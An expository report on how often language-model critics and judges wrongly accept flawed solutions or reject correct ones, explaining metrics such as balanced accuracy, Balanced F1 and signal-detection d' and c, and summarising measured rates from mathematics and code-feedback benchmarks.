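# False acceptance and false rejection in language-model critics

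## The two errors a critic can make and how they are measured

A language-model critic is a large language model that reads a proposed solution to a problem and judges whether it is correct. Papers also call critics verifiers, validators, judges, reviewers or overseers. The solution may be a proof, a worked numerical answer or a piece of code, and it was usually written by another language model, called the generator. A critic makes a false acceptance when it passes a solution that contains a mistake, and a false rejection when it flags a correct one. Critics seldom make the two errors equally often, and a single overall score doesn't show the difference.

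### What critics do, and what they do without

The simplest use of a critic is as a filter. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had generators attempt each problem 64 times, discarded the attempts the critic called incorrect, and measured what share of the rest were right. Critics also review code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own engineers' proposed changes and, as of October 2025, on more than 100,000 outside ones a day. Other critics grade models' answers. A developer who wants to know whether a new model beats an old one runs both on the same prompts and has a judge model count how many answers from each pass. In training, the critic's verdict can serve as the reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score proofs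 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor gaps and 0 if fatally flawed, then trained a generator to write proofs that earn high scores.

Most automatic checkers, by contrast, start from something a person has already established. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups checkers by what they compare a response with. Some match the final answer against a key, some run a program against a suite of tests, and some are language models that compare the response with a reference solution. These checkers also make mistakes. A crude one, for example, will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers.

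A critic here works without an answer key, tests or a model solution, which is usually called reference-free judging. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* for a judge that sees an image, a question and a candidate answer but no reference answer. The experimenters know the correct answer but use it only to score the judge. There are practical reasons to judge without a reference. Shao and colleagues point out that a proof often has no final number to match, that bad reasoning can produce a right number, and that an open problem has no known solution. Jin and Chen (2026) observe in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that many real software reviews have only the code and a description of what it should do.

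### Four outcomes and their names

Setting the critic's verdict against the truth gives four cases.

| | Critic accepts | Critic flags |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | true acceptance | false rejection |
| Solution is wrong | false acceptance | true rejection |

Each rate is calculated within a row of the table. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right solutions that the critic accepts, and the false rejection rate is 1 − TPR. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that the critic rejects, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − TNR. A false acceptance rate of 30% therefore means that the critic accepted 30% of the wrong solutions. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong is a different quantity, calculated within a column, and it depends on how many of the solutions were wrong to begin with.

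Counting these errors requires deciding both whether a solution is correct and whether the critic accepted it. Zhou and colleagues count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, instead had mathematicians check each step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a faulty step, compared with 51.8% for one set of olympiad-level problems. If a critic flags a solution that has a correct answer but a faulty step, that is a false rejection by the final-answer standard and a true rejection by the step-by-step standard.

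Some critics give a grade instead of a yes or no, so evaluators must decide which grades count as a rejection. Cai and colleagues collect four labels and count "probably incorrect" as a rejection. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad proofs, asks for a verdict on every step and treats one flagged step as a rejection of the whole proof. Some benchmarks are stricter and give credit only if the critic identifies the first wrong step. When a critic runs out of room before reaching a verdict, Zhou and colleagues score it as half an acceptance.

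### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a false positive is a reward for an incorrect response. Shao and colleagues use the term for an invalid proof that a model calls valid, and Jin and Chen use it for buggy code that a model passes. All of them treat "correct" as the positive class. Other authors treat a critic as an error detector, like a medical test for disease, so a positive is a flag and a false positive is a sound solution wrongly flagged.

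Two papers can choose opposite positive classes even when they use the same dataset. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues compute TPR on correct solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but treats "contains error" as the positive class. Its recall is therefore the share of faulty steps or proofs that the critic catches, which corresponds to TNR in Hard2Verify.

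Misreading the label can turn a result upside down. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 50% and a true positive rate of 76%. A reader who came to it from Jin and Chen would conclude that half the buggy programs slipped through. In fact the system flagged half of the *correct* programs and missed about a quarter of the buggy ones. (Of its 14 false positives, 43% were programs flagged for missing exception handling, which its authors regard as a reasonable demand for business software, so the question of what counts as right comes in here too.)

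From here on, "positive" means "judged correct", as in Gupta and Joshi. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" each keep the same meaning under either convention, so this report uses them instead of "false positive" and "false negative" wherever possible, including for results from papers that use the opposite labels.

### The base rate

Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 solutions, 100 of which are wrong. It accepts 96% of the right solutions and rejects 25% of the wrong ones.

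| | Accepts | Flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The critic gives the correct verdict on 889 of the 1,000 solutions, an accuracy of 88.9%, which is lower than the 90% it would score by accepting everything. Filtering reduces the share of wrong solutions only slightly, from 10% to 8% (75 of the 939 accepted). Most of the solutions the critic flags, 36 out of 61, are correct.

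Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 solutions are wrong. The same critic, with the same error rates, accepts 480 right solutions and rejects 125 wrong ones, and its accuracy falls to 60.5%. The accuracy fell because the base rate, the share of incorrect solutions in the set, changed. An accuracy figure quoted without the base rate is therefore not very informative.

Balanced accuracy removes the problem by averaging the two rates:

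balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2

The example critic's balanced accuracy is (96 + 25) / 2 = 60.5%, whatever the mix of correct and incorrect answers. A critic that accepts everything gets 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. Youden's J, an old statistic from diagnostic testing, rescales the figure so that these two useless critics score zero. It equals TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.21 for the example critic. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, in percent, to score checking programs that models write.

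Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give J a concrete meaning for grading. If a share x of a model's answers is truly right, the judge will report a share of

TPR · x + (1 − TNR) · (1 − x)

and any true difference between two models shrinks by the factor J. Suppose the example critic grades one generator that is right 50% of the time and another that is right 70% of the time. It will report 85.5% and 89.7%. Both look excellent, and a gap of 20 points has become a gap of 4.2.

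Collot and colleagues also compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the clean responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, and for comparing models it is. But A's 16 extra catches come with 64 extra false alarms, and because balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, a reader can't use it to decide whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms. Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which error a critic tends to make, since swapping the example critic's two rates leaves its score at 60.5%.

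Benchmarks of critique in mathematics often report a different average. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two rates and call it F1:

F1 = 2 · TPR · TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so the example critic scores 39.7%. Zheng and colleagues chose it to penalize both critics that find fault everywhere and critics that cannot find errors. Pandit and colleagues and *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) use the same formula under the name Balanced F1. The new name helps distinguish it from the ordinary F1 of machine learning, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and changes with both the base rate and the choice of positive class. On the 1,000 solutions in the table, the same verdicts give an ordinary F1 of 94.0% if "correct" is the positive class and 31.1% if "error" is.

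If a paper reports both averages but not the two rates behind them, a reader can calculate the rates as B ± √(B(B − F)), where B is the balanced accuracy and F is the harmonic F1. Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 58.94% and a Balanced F1 of 33.55% for GPT-4.1 on whole solutions, which gives rates of about 97.6% and 20.3%. The formula doesn't determine which rate is which, but their remark that weak critics mark nearly every step as correct suggests that 97.6% is the rate of accepting correct solutions.

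### Discrimination and the criterion

Two critics can have very different error rates and still be equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, makes this idea precise. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the standard model, in which each case produces some amount of evidence and the observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For a critic, the signal is an error in the solution. Wrong solutions tend to produce more evidence of error than right ones, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap, and the critic has to choose a threshold.

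Let H be the hit rate, the share of wrong solutions that the critic flags (the same thing as TNR), and let FA be the false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions that it flags (the false rejection rate). Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. A positive c means that the critic wants strong evidence before it flags anything, so it is lenient toward the work. A negative c means that it is strict.

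| | Flags wrong solutions | Flags right solutions | d' | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral critic | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Lenient critic | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 74% |

The neutral critic's two error rates are equal, at 16%. The lenient critic misses half of all errors but almost never rejects a sound solution. Both distinguish right from wrong work equally well and differ only in their threshold for accepting a solution. Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate, but it still falls by ten points when the threshold moves from neutral to lenient, even though the critic's ability to tell right from wrong has not changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of plain accuracy, which can change because a judge distinguishes better or because it rejects work more readily.

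The critic in the base-rate example has a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.2, so it is lenient and poor at telling good work from bad. Moving its threshold to the neutral point would make its false acceptance and false rejection rates equal, at roughly 30% each. Instructing it to be stricter could not bring both rates below that level.

Poor discrimination can also produce a lopsided pattern when the line stays fixed. If a critic flags only what looks worse than nearly all sound work, so that its false-alarm rate stays at 2.3%, it misses 16% of errors when d' is 3. Subtler errors lower d', and the critic then misses 50% at a d' of 2 and 84% at a d' of 1. Its treatment of right solutions has not changed, but c rises from 0.5 to 1.5 because c measures the line from the midpoint and the midpoint has moved. A rise in c is therefore good evidence of growing leniency only when d' has stayed about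 the same.

The sign of c, like the word "positive", needs care. Cai and colleagues treat a correct answer as the signal, which leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a lower c in their paper means more willingness to accept. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, use the convention given here. They warn that the textbook word for a high criterion, "conservative", can mislead because it means slow to report an error, which most people would call lenient in a reviewer.

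These formulas assume that the two curves have the same width, which can't be checked from a single pair of rates. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends fitting a model that lets the widths differ, but that requires graded confidence rather than yes-or-no answers. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z, so researchers adjust extreme rates slightly inward before calculating d' and c. Since d' is a difference and c is half a sum, the standard error of d' is twice that of c when the right and wrong solutions are separate samples, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri note of their own tests. An experiment can therefore easily detect a shift in c but miss a change in d' of the same size.

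Developers sometimes make a critic strict or lenient on purpose. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive critic for training a code generator, where the aim is to catch as many mistakes as possible, but want few false alarms from a critic whose output human programmers see, because people stop using a noisy reviewer. To distinguish leniency, deliberate or accidental, from inability, an experimenter has to test the critic on both correct and incorrect solutions. If a study uses only correct solutions, a falling false-alarm rate could mean that the critic has improved or just that it rejects fewer solutions of any kind.

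## Measured rates in mathematics and other reasoning

### ProcessBench

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, tests critics on 3,400 worked solutions, of which 2,221 contain a faulty step and 1,179 do not. The problems come from the public collections GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both up to olympiad level). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

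Mathematicians with doctoral-level training then looked for the first faulty step in each solution, using a reference solution. Three people read each one, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Solutions were kept only if three readers gave the same answer, which removed about 30% of them. Readers disagreed most about faulty solutions to hard problems. Among the Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, the first three readers were unanimous on only 48% of the faulty ones, compared with 80% of the correct ones. Errors that mathematicians disagree about are probably hard for critics to find too, so critics may do somewhat better on ProcessBench than on the same generators' unfiltered output.

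The critic receives the problem and the numbered steps. It must return the number of the first faulty step, or −1 if it finds none. In the table below, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct solutions for which the critic returned −1. The second is the percentage of faulty solutions for which it correctly identified the first faulty step.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
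|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.9 / 88.9 | 95.1 / 83.5 | 95.6 / 80.2 | 91.7 / 74.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.2 / 70.0 | 76.6 / 54.4 | 58.4 / 45.8 | 65.6 / 45.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.3 / 81.6 | 79.3 / 78.1 | 54.6 / 61.4 | 68.0 / 55.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.9 / 72.5 | 94.6 / 43.3 | 94.1 / 31.0 | 90.5 / 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.9 / 62.8 | 93.1 / 46.3 | 92.6 / 38.7 | 90.9 / 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100.0 / 7.7 | 98.3 / 3.4 | 99.1 / 2.1 | 98.3 / 0.9 |
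| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2 / 44.4 | 2.7 / 41.9 | 1.5 / 32.4 | 0.8 / 32.0 |

These scores are now out of date, though the table is still useful for showing how much critics' behaviour varies. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the original ProcessBench prompt to Qwen3-8B, a model one ninth the size of Qwen2.5-72B. On OlympiadBench, it passed 76.1% of the correct solutions and located the error in 54.0% of the faulty ones, both higher than GPT-4o's rates.

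Llama-3.3-70B fits the usual complaint that critics are too lenient. As problems get harder, it still accepts more than 90% of correct solutions, but the share of errors it locates falls from 72.5% to 28.2%. This is roughly what would happen if its standard for flagging errors stayed the same while the errors became subtler. GPT-4o instead rejects more correct solutions as difficulty rises, from 8.8% on grade-school problems to 41.6% on OlympiadBench. Llama-3.1-8B, from the same family as the 70B model, rejects almost everything.

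The open models' scores come from majority votes over eight answers, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini answered once, so comparisons between the two groups need caution. Voting can change a score greatly. Llama-3.1-70B passed 69.9% of correct OlympiadBench solutions by vote, but only 32.4% when Zheng and colleagues took a single answer.

The second figure in each cell poses a more serious problem because it counts both passing a faulty solution and flagging it at the wrong step. Only a pass is a false acceptance. GPT-4o failed on 54.2% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, so its false acceptance rate on them could be anywhere from zero to 54.2%. Its false rejection rate was 41.6%, which falls within that range, so we can't tell from its ProcessBench score which of the two rates is higher.

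For some critics, subtracting the reported TNR from one greatly overstates the false acceptance rate. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 67.6% of faulty OlympiadBench solutions, but its false acceptance rate should be about 1.5% or less, because it passed only 1.5% of correct solutions and a critic with any ability passes faulty solutions no more often than correct ones.

### Hard2Verify

Experiments first measured verdict-only rates on ProcessBench solutions in 2026, and they are covered below with the effects of instructions. Hard2Verify is the best source for directly comparing the two ways of counting. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from olympiads held or released since 2024 and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proof-style solutions. They kept 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps. The 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent an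 average of 90 minutes grading each solution, and three rounds of review followed.

Under the strict grading, a step failed if it contained a mistake, left out a case, made an unsupported leap or relied on an earlier faulty step. By this standard 58% of the steps were correct, but few solutions were correct from start to finish. For Claude Sonnet 4, only 4 out of 72 were. The published percentages imply a total of 42 correct solutions and 158 faulty ones.

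Pandit and colleagues asked 23 general-purpose models to label every step of a solution as correct or incorrect, and counted the solution as rejected if the model labeled any step incorrect. The table gives results for seven of the models. The "Verdict alone" column gives the false acceptance rate. The last column also counts the rejection of a faulty solution as a failure if the first step the model labeled incorrect was not the first faulty one.

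| Critic | False rejection | False acceptance, verdict alone | Failure on faulty solutions, location required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14% | 6% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 9% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 17% | 48% |
| o3 | 10% | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 84% | 96% |

The last column is calculated from the balanced accuracy that Pandit and colleagues report for the same outputs when the critic must also locate the error. Doubling that figure and subtracting the rate of accepting correct solutions gives the rate of locating errors in faulty ones. For GPT-5 this is 2 × 76.72 − 85.71, or 67.7%, so it fails to locate the error in 32.3% of faulty solutions. Pandit and colleagues also ran a test in which the critic returned only the number of the first faulty step, but that format changes the critic's behaviour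 as well as the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 81% of correct solutions when it labelled every step and 52% when it returned only a step number.

Whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do worse on faulty or correct solutions depends on the scoring. When critics must also locate the mistake, these two fail on faulty solutions more than twice as often as they reject correct ones. When only the verdict counts, their false rejection rate is higher than their false acceptance rate. Weaker critics do worse on faulty solutions even when only the verdict counts, and GPT-4.1 accepts 80% of them. By that measure, 20 of the 23 models had a higher false acceptance rate than false rejection rate, and the exceptions were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini.

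The exceptions are weak evidence. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of 42 correct solutions (14%) and wrongly accepted 10 of 158 faulty ones (6%), but sampling error alone could produce a gap of that size. It is fair to say that the strongest critics of 2025 showed no sign of the bias toward leniency found in the weak ones, but not that they had become too strict.

GPT-5 had a higher rate of false acceptance than false rejection on individual steps, but the reverse on whole solutions. It accepted 94.4% of correct steps and rejected 78.7% of faulty ones, while it accepted 85.7% of correct solutions and rejected 93.7% of faulty ones. A solution has about nine steps, and a critic rejects it by flagging any one of them, so the critic has several chances to catch a faulty solution or wrongly reject a correct one. The benchmark also counts steps that inherit an earlier error as faulty. This widens the difference,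 since a critic that overlooks the first mistake will tend to accept the steps built on it, and each counts as another false acceptance.

Pandit and colleagues' main finding about weak critics, based on these step-level figures, is that they accept almost every step, whether correct or faulty. From the strongest critic to the weakest, the share of faulty steps rejected fell towards zero while the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%. Llama-3.3-70B rejected 10% of faulty steps and accepted 98% of correct ones. The ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need a minimum level of that ability to find errors at all.

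Some of the measured leniency may come from a difference in standards between annotators and critics. Pandit and colleagues found that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, repeatedly passed claims that were incomplete or under-justified. In one proof by cases, it passed a step that the annotators had failed because the generator dealt with a single case and ignored another. The annotators had official solutions and written instructions to fail such gaps, whereas the critics were told only to check whether the content was correct, consistent with what came before and free of inherited errors. A critic that passes a true but poorly supported claim has arguably followed its instructions. This difference could well explain part of a false acceptance rate of 80%, but not all of it.

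The trend also doesn't hold for process reward models, which are trained to score each step rather than write a review. Pandit and colleagues tested six, and five had a higher false rejection rate than false acceptance rate on whole solutions. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected 96% of faulty solutions and 82% of correct ones. A cutoff on step scores can easily cause this, because one low score anywhere in a long solution is enough to reject it.

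### Flags in the wrong place

A critic that flags the wrong step in a faulty solution may have noticed a later consequence of the mistake, or it may have made a lucky guess. Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, recorded enough detail to distinguish the two. They adapted 270 problems from a well-known book of olympiad training material and collected a total of two solutions to each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and PaLM 2. They then marked the first wrong passage in every faulty solution by hand. A critic had to copy out the sentence containing the first error or write "No mistake".

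Without a reference solution to consult, GPT-4 gave usable verdicts on 435 faulty solutions. This is what it did with them:

| GPT-4's verdict on a faulty solution | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the first wrong passage | 111 | 26% |
| Flagged something later | 145 | 33% |
| Flagged something earlier | 66 | 15% |
| Passed the solution | 113 | 26% |

(These shares come from Mao and colleagues' counts, with which the sensitivities printed in the same paper do not agree.)

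If only the first row counts as success, GPT-4 failed on 74% of faulty solutions, although its false acceptance rate was 26%. The late flags are ambiguous, since the critic may have found a real consequence of the error or a second mistake. The early flags are easier to interpret, because GPT-4 objected to a correct passage before the actual error. Scoring only the verdict counts these as true rejections, even though the critic would have raised the same false alarm if the rest of the solution had been correct. So while requiring the right location may overstate false acceptance, scoring only the verdict somewhat overstates the critic's ability to find errors.

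The better score depends on the critic's job. A filter that discards rejected solutions needs only the verdict, but a reviewer that sends a programmer or a mathematician to the wrong line is much less useful than its true rejection suggests. The 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues sensibly separates the two errors, calling a pass an "under-critical" mistake and a misplaced flag "inaccurate step identification", but its headline TNR counts a rejection only if the critic also locates the error. On Hard2Verify, the paper gives Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode a TNR of 12.8%, which looks like a false acceptance rate of 87%, whereas Pandit and colleagues' verdict-only figure for the same model is 42%.

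### Critics that reject correct solutions

When scored only on its verdict, GPT-4 accepted 26% of the faulty solutions in CHAMP and rejected 30% of the 96 correct ones. GPT-4 Turbo was stricter, accepting 13% of the faulty solutions and rejecting 48% of the correct ones.

Mao and colleagues then gave the critics their own complete, checked solutions to the 270 problems, as though students had submitted them. GPT-4 flagged 190 of the 270, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 161, and GPT-3.5 flagged just 4.

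GPT-3.5 rarely rejected correct work because it rarely rejected anything, so its low rate of false rejection does not show that it was the better judge. On a set of 270 model-written solutions, 238 of them faulty, it raised only 6 flags, and it gave no usable verdict on 80 of the human-written solutions. GPT-4 could find errors, but it also flagged 70% of the correct human-written solutions and 30% of the correct model-written ones.

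This gap has at least two possible explanations, and the CHAMP results can't distinguish between them. GPT-4 may have rejected solutions because of the way people write mathematics, for instance because they leave out steps they think are obvious. The difficulty of the problems may also explain the gap. Mao and colleagues wrote solutions to all 270 problems, but the models produced fully correct solutions mainly to the problems that were easy for them, and a critic can check an easy solution with more confidence.

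A similar contrast appears in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of long solutions that covers medicine and science. Experts had either approved each solution or marked specific errors in it, and the researchers asked five models for a verdict and an explanation. Three of the sets concern general reasoning. In the medical set, clinicians assessed GPT-4's reasoning on licensing-exam questions, which were chosen so that it got about 80% of them wrong. The science set uses graduate-level questions from the GPQA benchmark. Its correct solutions are step-by-step versions of the question writers' explanations. GPT-4 drafted its 191 flawed solutions to be deceptive, and experts usually revised them. The theorem set pairs 95 expert-written solutions with copies into which GPT-4 inserted an error.

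| Critic | Medicine | Science | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0 / 22 | 45 / 4 | 23 / 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 / 21 | 42 / 8 | 32 / 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 / 44 | 62 / 4 | 47 / 6 |
| GPT-4o | 2 / 52 | 34 / 25 | 29 / 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 / 76 | 46 / 32 | 35 / 15 |

Each cell gives the false rejection rate and then the false acceptance rate, in percent, based on the verdict alone. All five critics were lenient in medicine and strict in the other two sets. Between medicine and science, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false acceptance rate fell from 44% to 4%, and its false rejection rate rose from 6% to 62%. A critic's leniency is therefore not fixed across subjects.

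How Recchia and colleagues built the sets probably explains much of this. They chose the medical questions because a GPT-4 model got most of them wrong, and other models trained on similar material may well share its misconceptions. The correct medical answers are ones GPT-4 wrote to questions it could handle. A clinician taking the same test with internet access accepted 56% of the wrong answers and rejected 8% of the right ones, which is about as lopsided as GPT-4o's results. In the science and theorem sets, by contrast, the correct solutions originally came from human authors, as in CHAMP, and every critic rejected more than a fifth of them.

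The critics' explanations were less accurate than their verdicts. o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed science solutions but described the annotated error in only 62%. Part of this shortfall must come from the annotations. When Recchia and colleagues showed a model both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked for the first error, its answer matched the annotation 74% of the time. Experts and models can both recognize that a solution is flawed but disagree about where it first goes wrong, and any benchmark that requires the location will count some of those disagreements as misses.

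*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst results for critics. The study used 455 problems from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, from which the organisers choose each year's questions. Seven evaluators graded models' solutions and found nearly all wrong, often because of plain fallacies such as inferring a general claim from a few examples or citing a theorem that doesn't exist. The researchers then paired wrong solutions with correct ones from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and asked models to judge each solution.

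| Critic | Called correct solutions correct | Called wrong solutions correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52% | 50% |
| o1 | 31% | 39% |
| o1-mini | 36% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 26% | 31% |

False rejection is the larger error for four of the five models. o3-mini rejected 74% of correct solutions and accepted 31% of wrong ones, so its verdicts had almost nothing to do with whether the solutions were correct. Its high false rejection rate is therefore not evidence that it applied a strict standard. When a critic calls solutions correct at the same rate whether or not they are, its two error rates add up to 100%, and which one is larger depends only on whether it says "correct" more or less than half the time. A second test supports this reading. Mahdavi and colleagues showed each model a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem and said that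 exactly one was right. The models picked the right one between 46% and 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Hard2Verify gives some reason to doubt that reasoning models were as poor at judging olympiad proofs in early 2025 as *Brains vs. Bytes* suggests. Nearly half of Hard2Verify's problems come from the same shortlists, and on that benchmark DeepSeek-R1 accepted 83% of correct solutions and rejected 65% of faulty ones. The two studies used different prompts and problems, and perhaps different versions of the model. People wrote the correct solutions in *Brains vs. Bytes*, whereas models wrote those in Hard2Verify. *Brains vs. Bytes* is the third collection in which critics rejected a large share of correct human-written work. If some of the solutions from the website skip steps or contain slips, a few of those rejections were correct.

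Human authorship can't fully explain false rejections, since GPT-4o rejected 42% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, all of which were written by models. But the pattern is regular enough to matter when interpreting a false rejection rate. Rates measured on model-written solutions are more relevant to filtering a model's output, while the rates from CHAMP are more relevant to checking human proofs, although the critics in that study are now very old.

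### The rates side by side

In the table below, "up to" marks results where the critic had to identify the step containing the error, so these figures count flags on the wrong step as well as false acceptances. The strongest critics listed date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 may well behave differently.

| Study | Critic | Solutions judged | False rejection | False acceptance | Location required |
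|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | o1-mini | OlympiadBench, model-written | 4% | up to 20% | yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | OlympiadBench, model-written | 42% | up to 54% | yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | OlympiadBench, model-written | 6% | up to 69% | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B | OlympiadBench, model-written | 24% | up to 46% | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | Hard2Verify proofs | 6% | up to 87% | yes |
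| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Hard2Verify proofs | 14% | up to 32% | yes |
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Hard2Verify proofs | 14% | 6% | no |
| Pandit and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard2Verify proofs | 19% | 9% | no |
| Pandit and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Hard2Verify proofs | 2% | 41% | no |
| Pandit and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Hard2Verify proofs | 2% | 80% | no |
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Competition problems, model-written | 30% | 26% | no |
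| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Competition problems, model-written | 48% | 13% | no |
| Mao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Competition problems, human-written, all correct | 70% | not measured | no |
| Recchia and colleagues | o3-mini | Medical answers | 0% | 22% | no |
| Recchia and colleagues | o3-mini | Graduate-level science | 45% | 4% | no |
| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4o | Medical answers | 2% | 52% | no |
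| Recchia and colleagues | GPT-4o | Graduate-level science | 34% | 25% | no |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Olympiad shortlist proofs | 52% | 43% | no |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | o1 | Olympiad shortlist proofs | 69% | 39% | no |

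## Measured rates in code

Studies of critics in code disagree about which error is more common, sometimes even for the same model. Models that judge written feedback on programs accept most of the bad feedback. Models that judge whole programs, and the checking programs that models write, reject correct programs more often than they accept incorrect ones.

### Feedback on student programs

The best-documented case of leniency is in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Fourteen models served as generators, which corrected the programs and wrote comments explaining each student's mistakes line by line. The same fourteen models then judged all the comments. A judge received the assignment, the student's program, the correction, the comments and the test results, and labelled each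 comment valid or invalid after a brief analysis.

Human experts labelled comments from six generators as valid or invalid. They counted a comment as valid if it identified a real problem, suggested an improvement in code quality or merely explained the code. Invalid comments gave wrong advice or referred to code that didn't exist. The published counts add up to 5,973 comments, of which 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

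Most of the judges falsely rejected fewer than 4% of the valid comments but falsely accepted more than 75% of the invalid ones. Because so few comments were invalid, the high false-acceptance rate barely lowered overall accuracy, as in the base-rate example.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). Its d' is about 1.1, the same as for a judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. Its c is about 0.4, compared with 1.2 for that judge. So Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged comments more readily, but it was probably no better than the others at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

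The judges also tended to miss the same mistakes. The fourteen judges unanimously recognized 58% of the valid comments but only 2% of the invalid ones, and all of them missed the same 26% of the invalid comments. Some of this leniency may come from the prompt, which attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and included a worked example of a valid comment. Jain and colleagues didn't test whether either detail mattered.

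### A veto vote and a regression correction

When Jain and colleagues estimated what share of each generator's comments was valid, a single judge could be off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of the fourteen judges was still too lenient, rejecting only 19.2% of invalid comments, because most judges made the same error. The majority's estimates were off by up to 14.8 points, though much of that error came from the 9.7% of verdicts that were missing or unusable. After the researchers repaired most of those verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

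They then tried a veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of fourteen votes are "invalid". This raised the TNR to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%, and cut the largest error to 2.8 points. They needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

The veto still accepts 69% of invalid comments, but it estimates the share of valid comments well because its two errors nearly cancel. At the overall base rate, it wrongly accepts about 5.2% of all comments and wrongly rejects about 4.2%, so the estimate is only one point too high. The same error rates would give a bad estimate for a poor generator. If half of a generator's comments were invalid, the estimated share of valid comments would be 82%.

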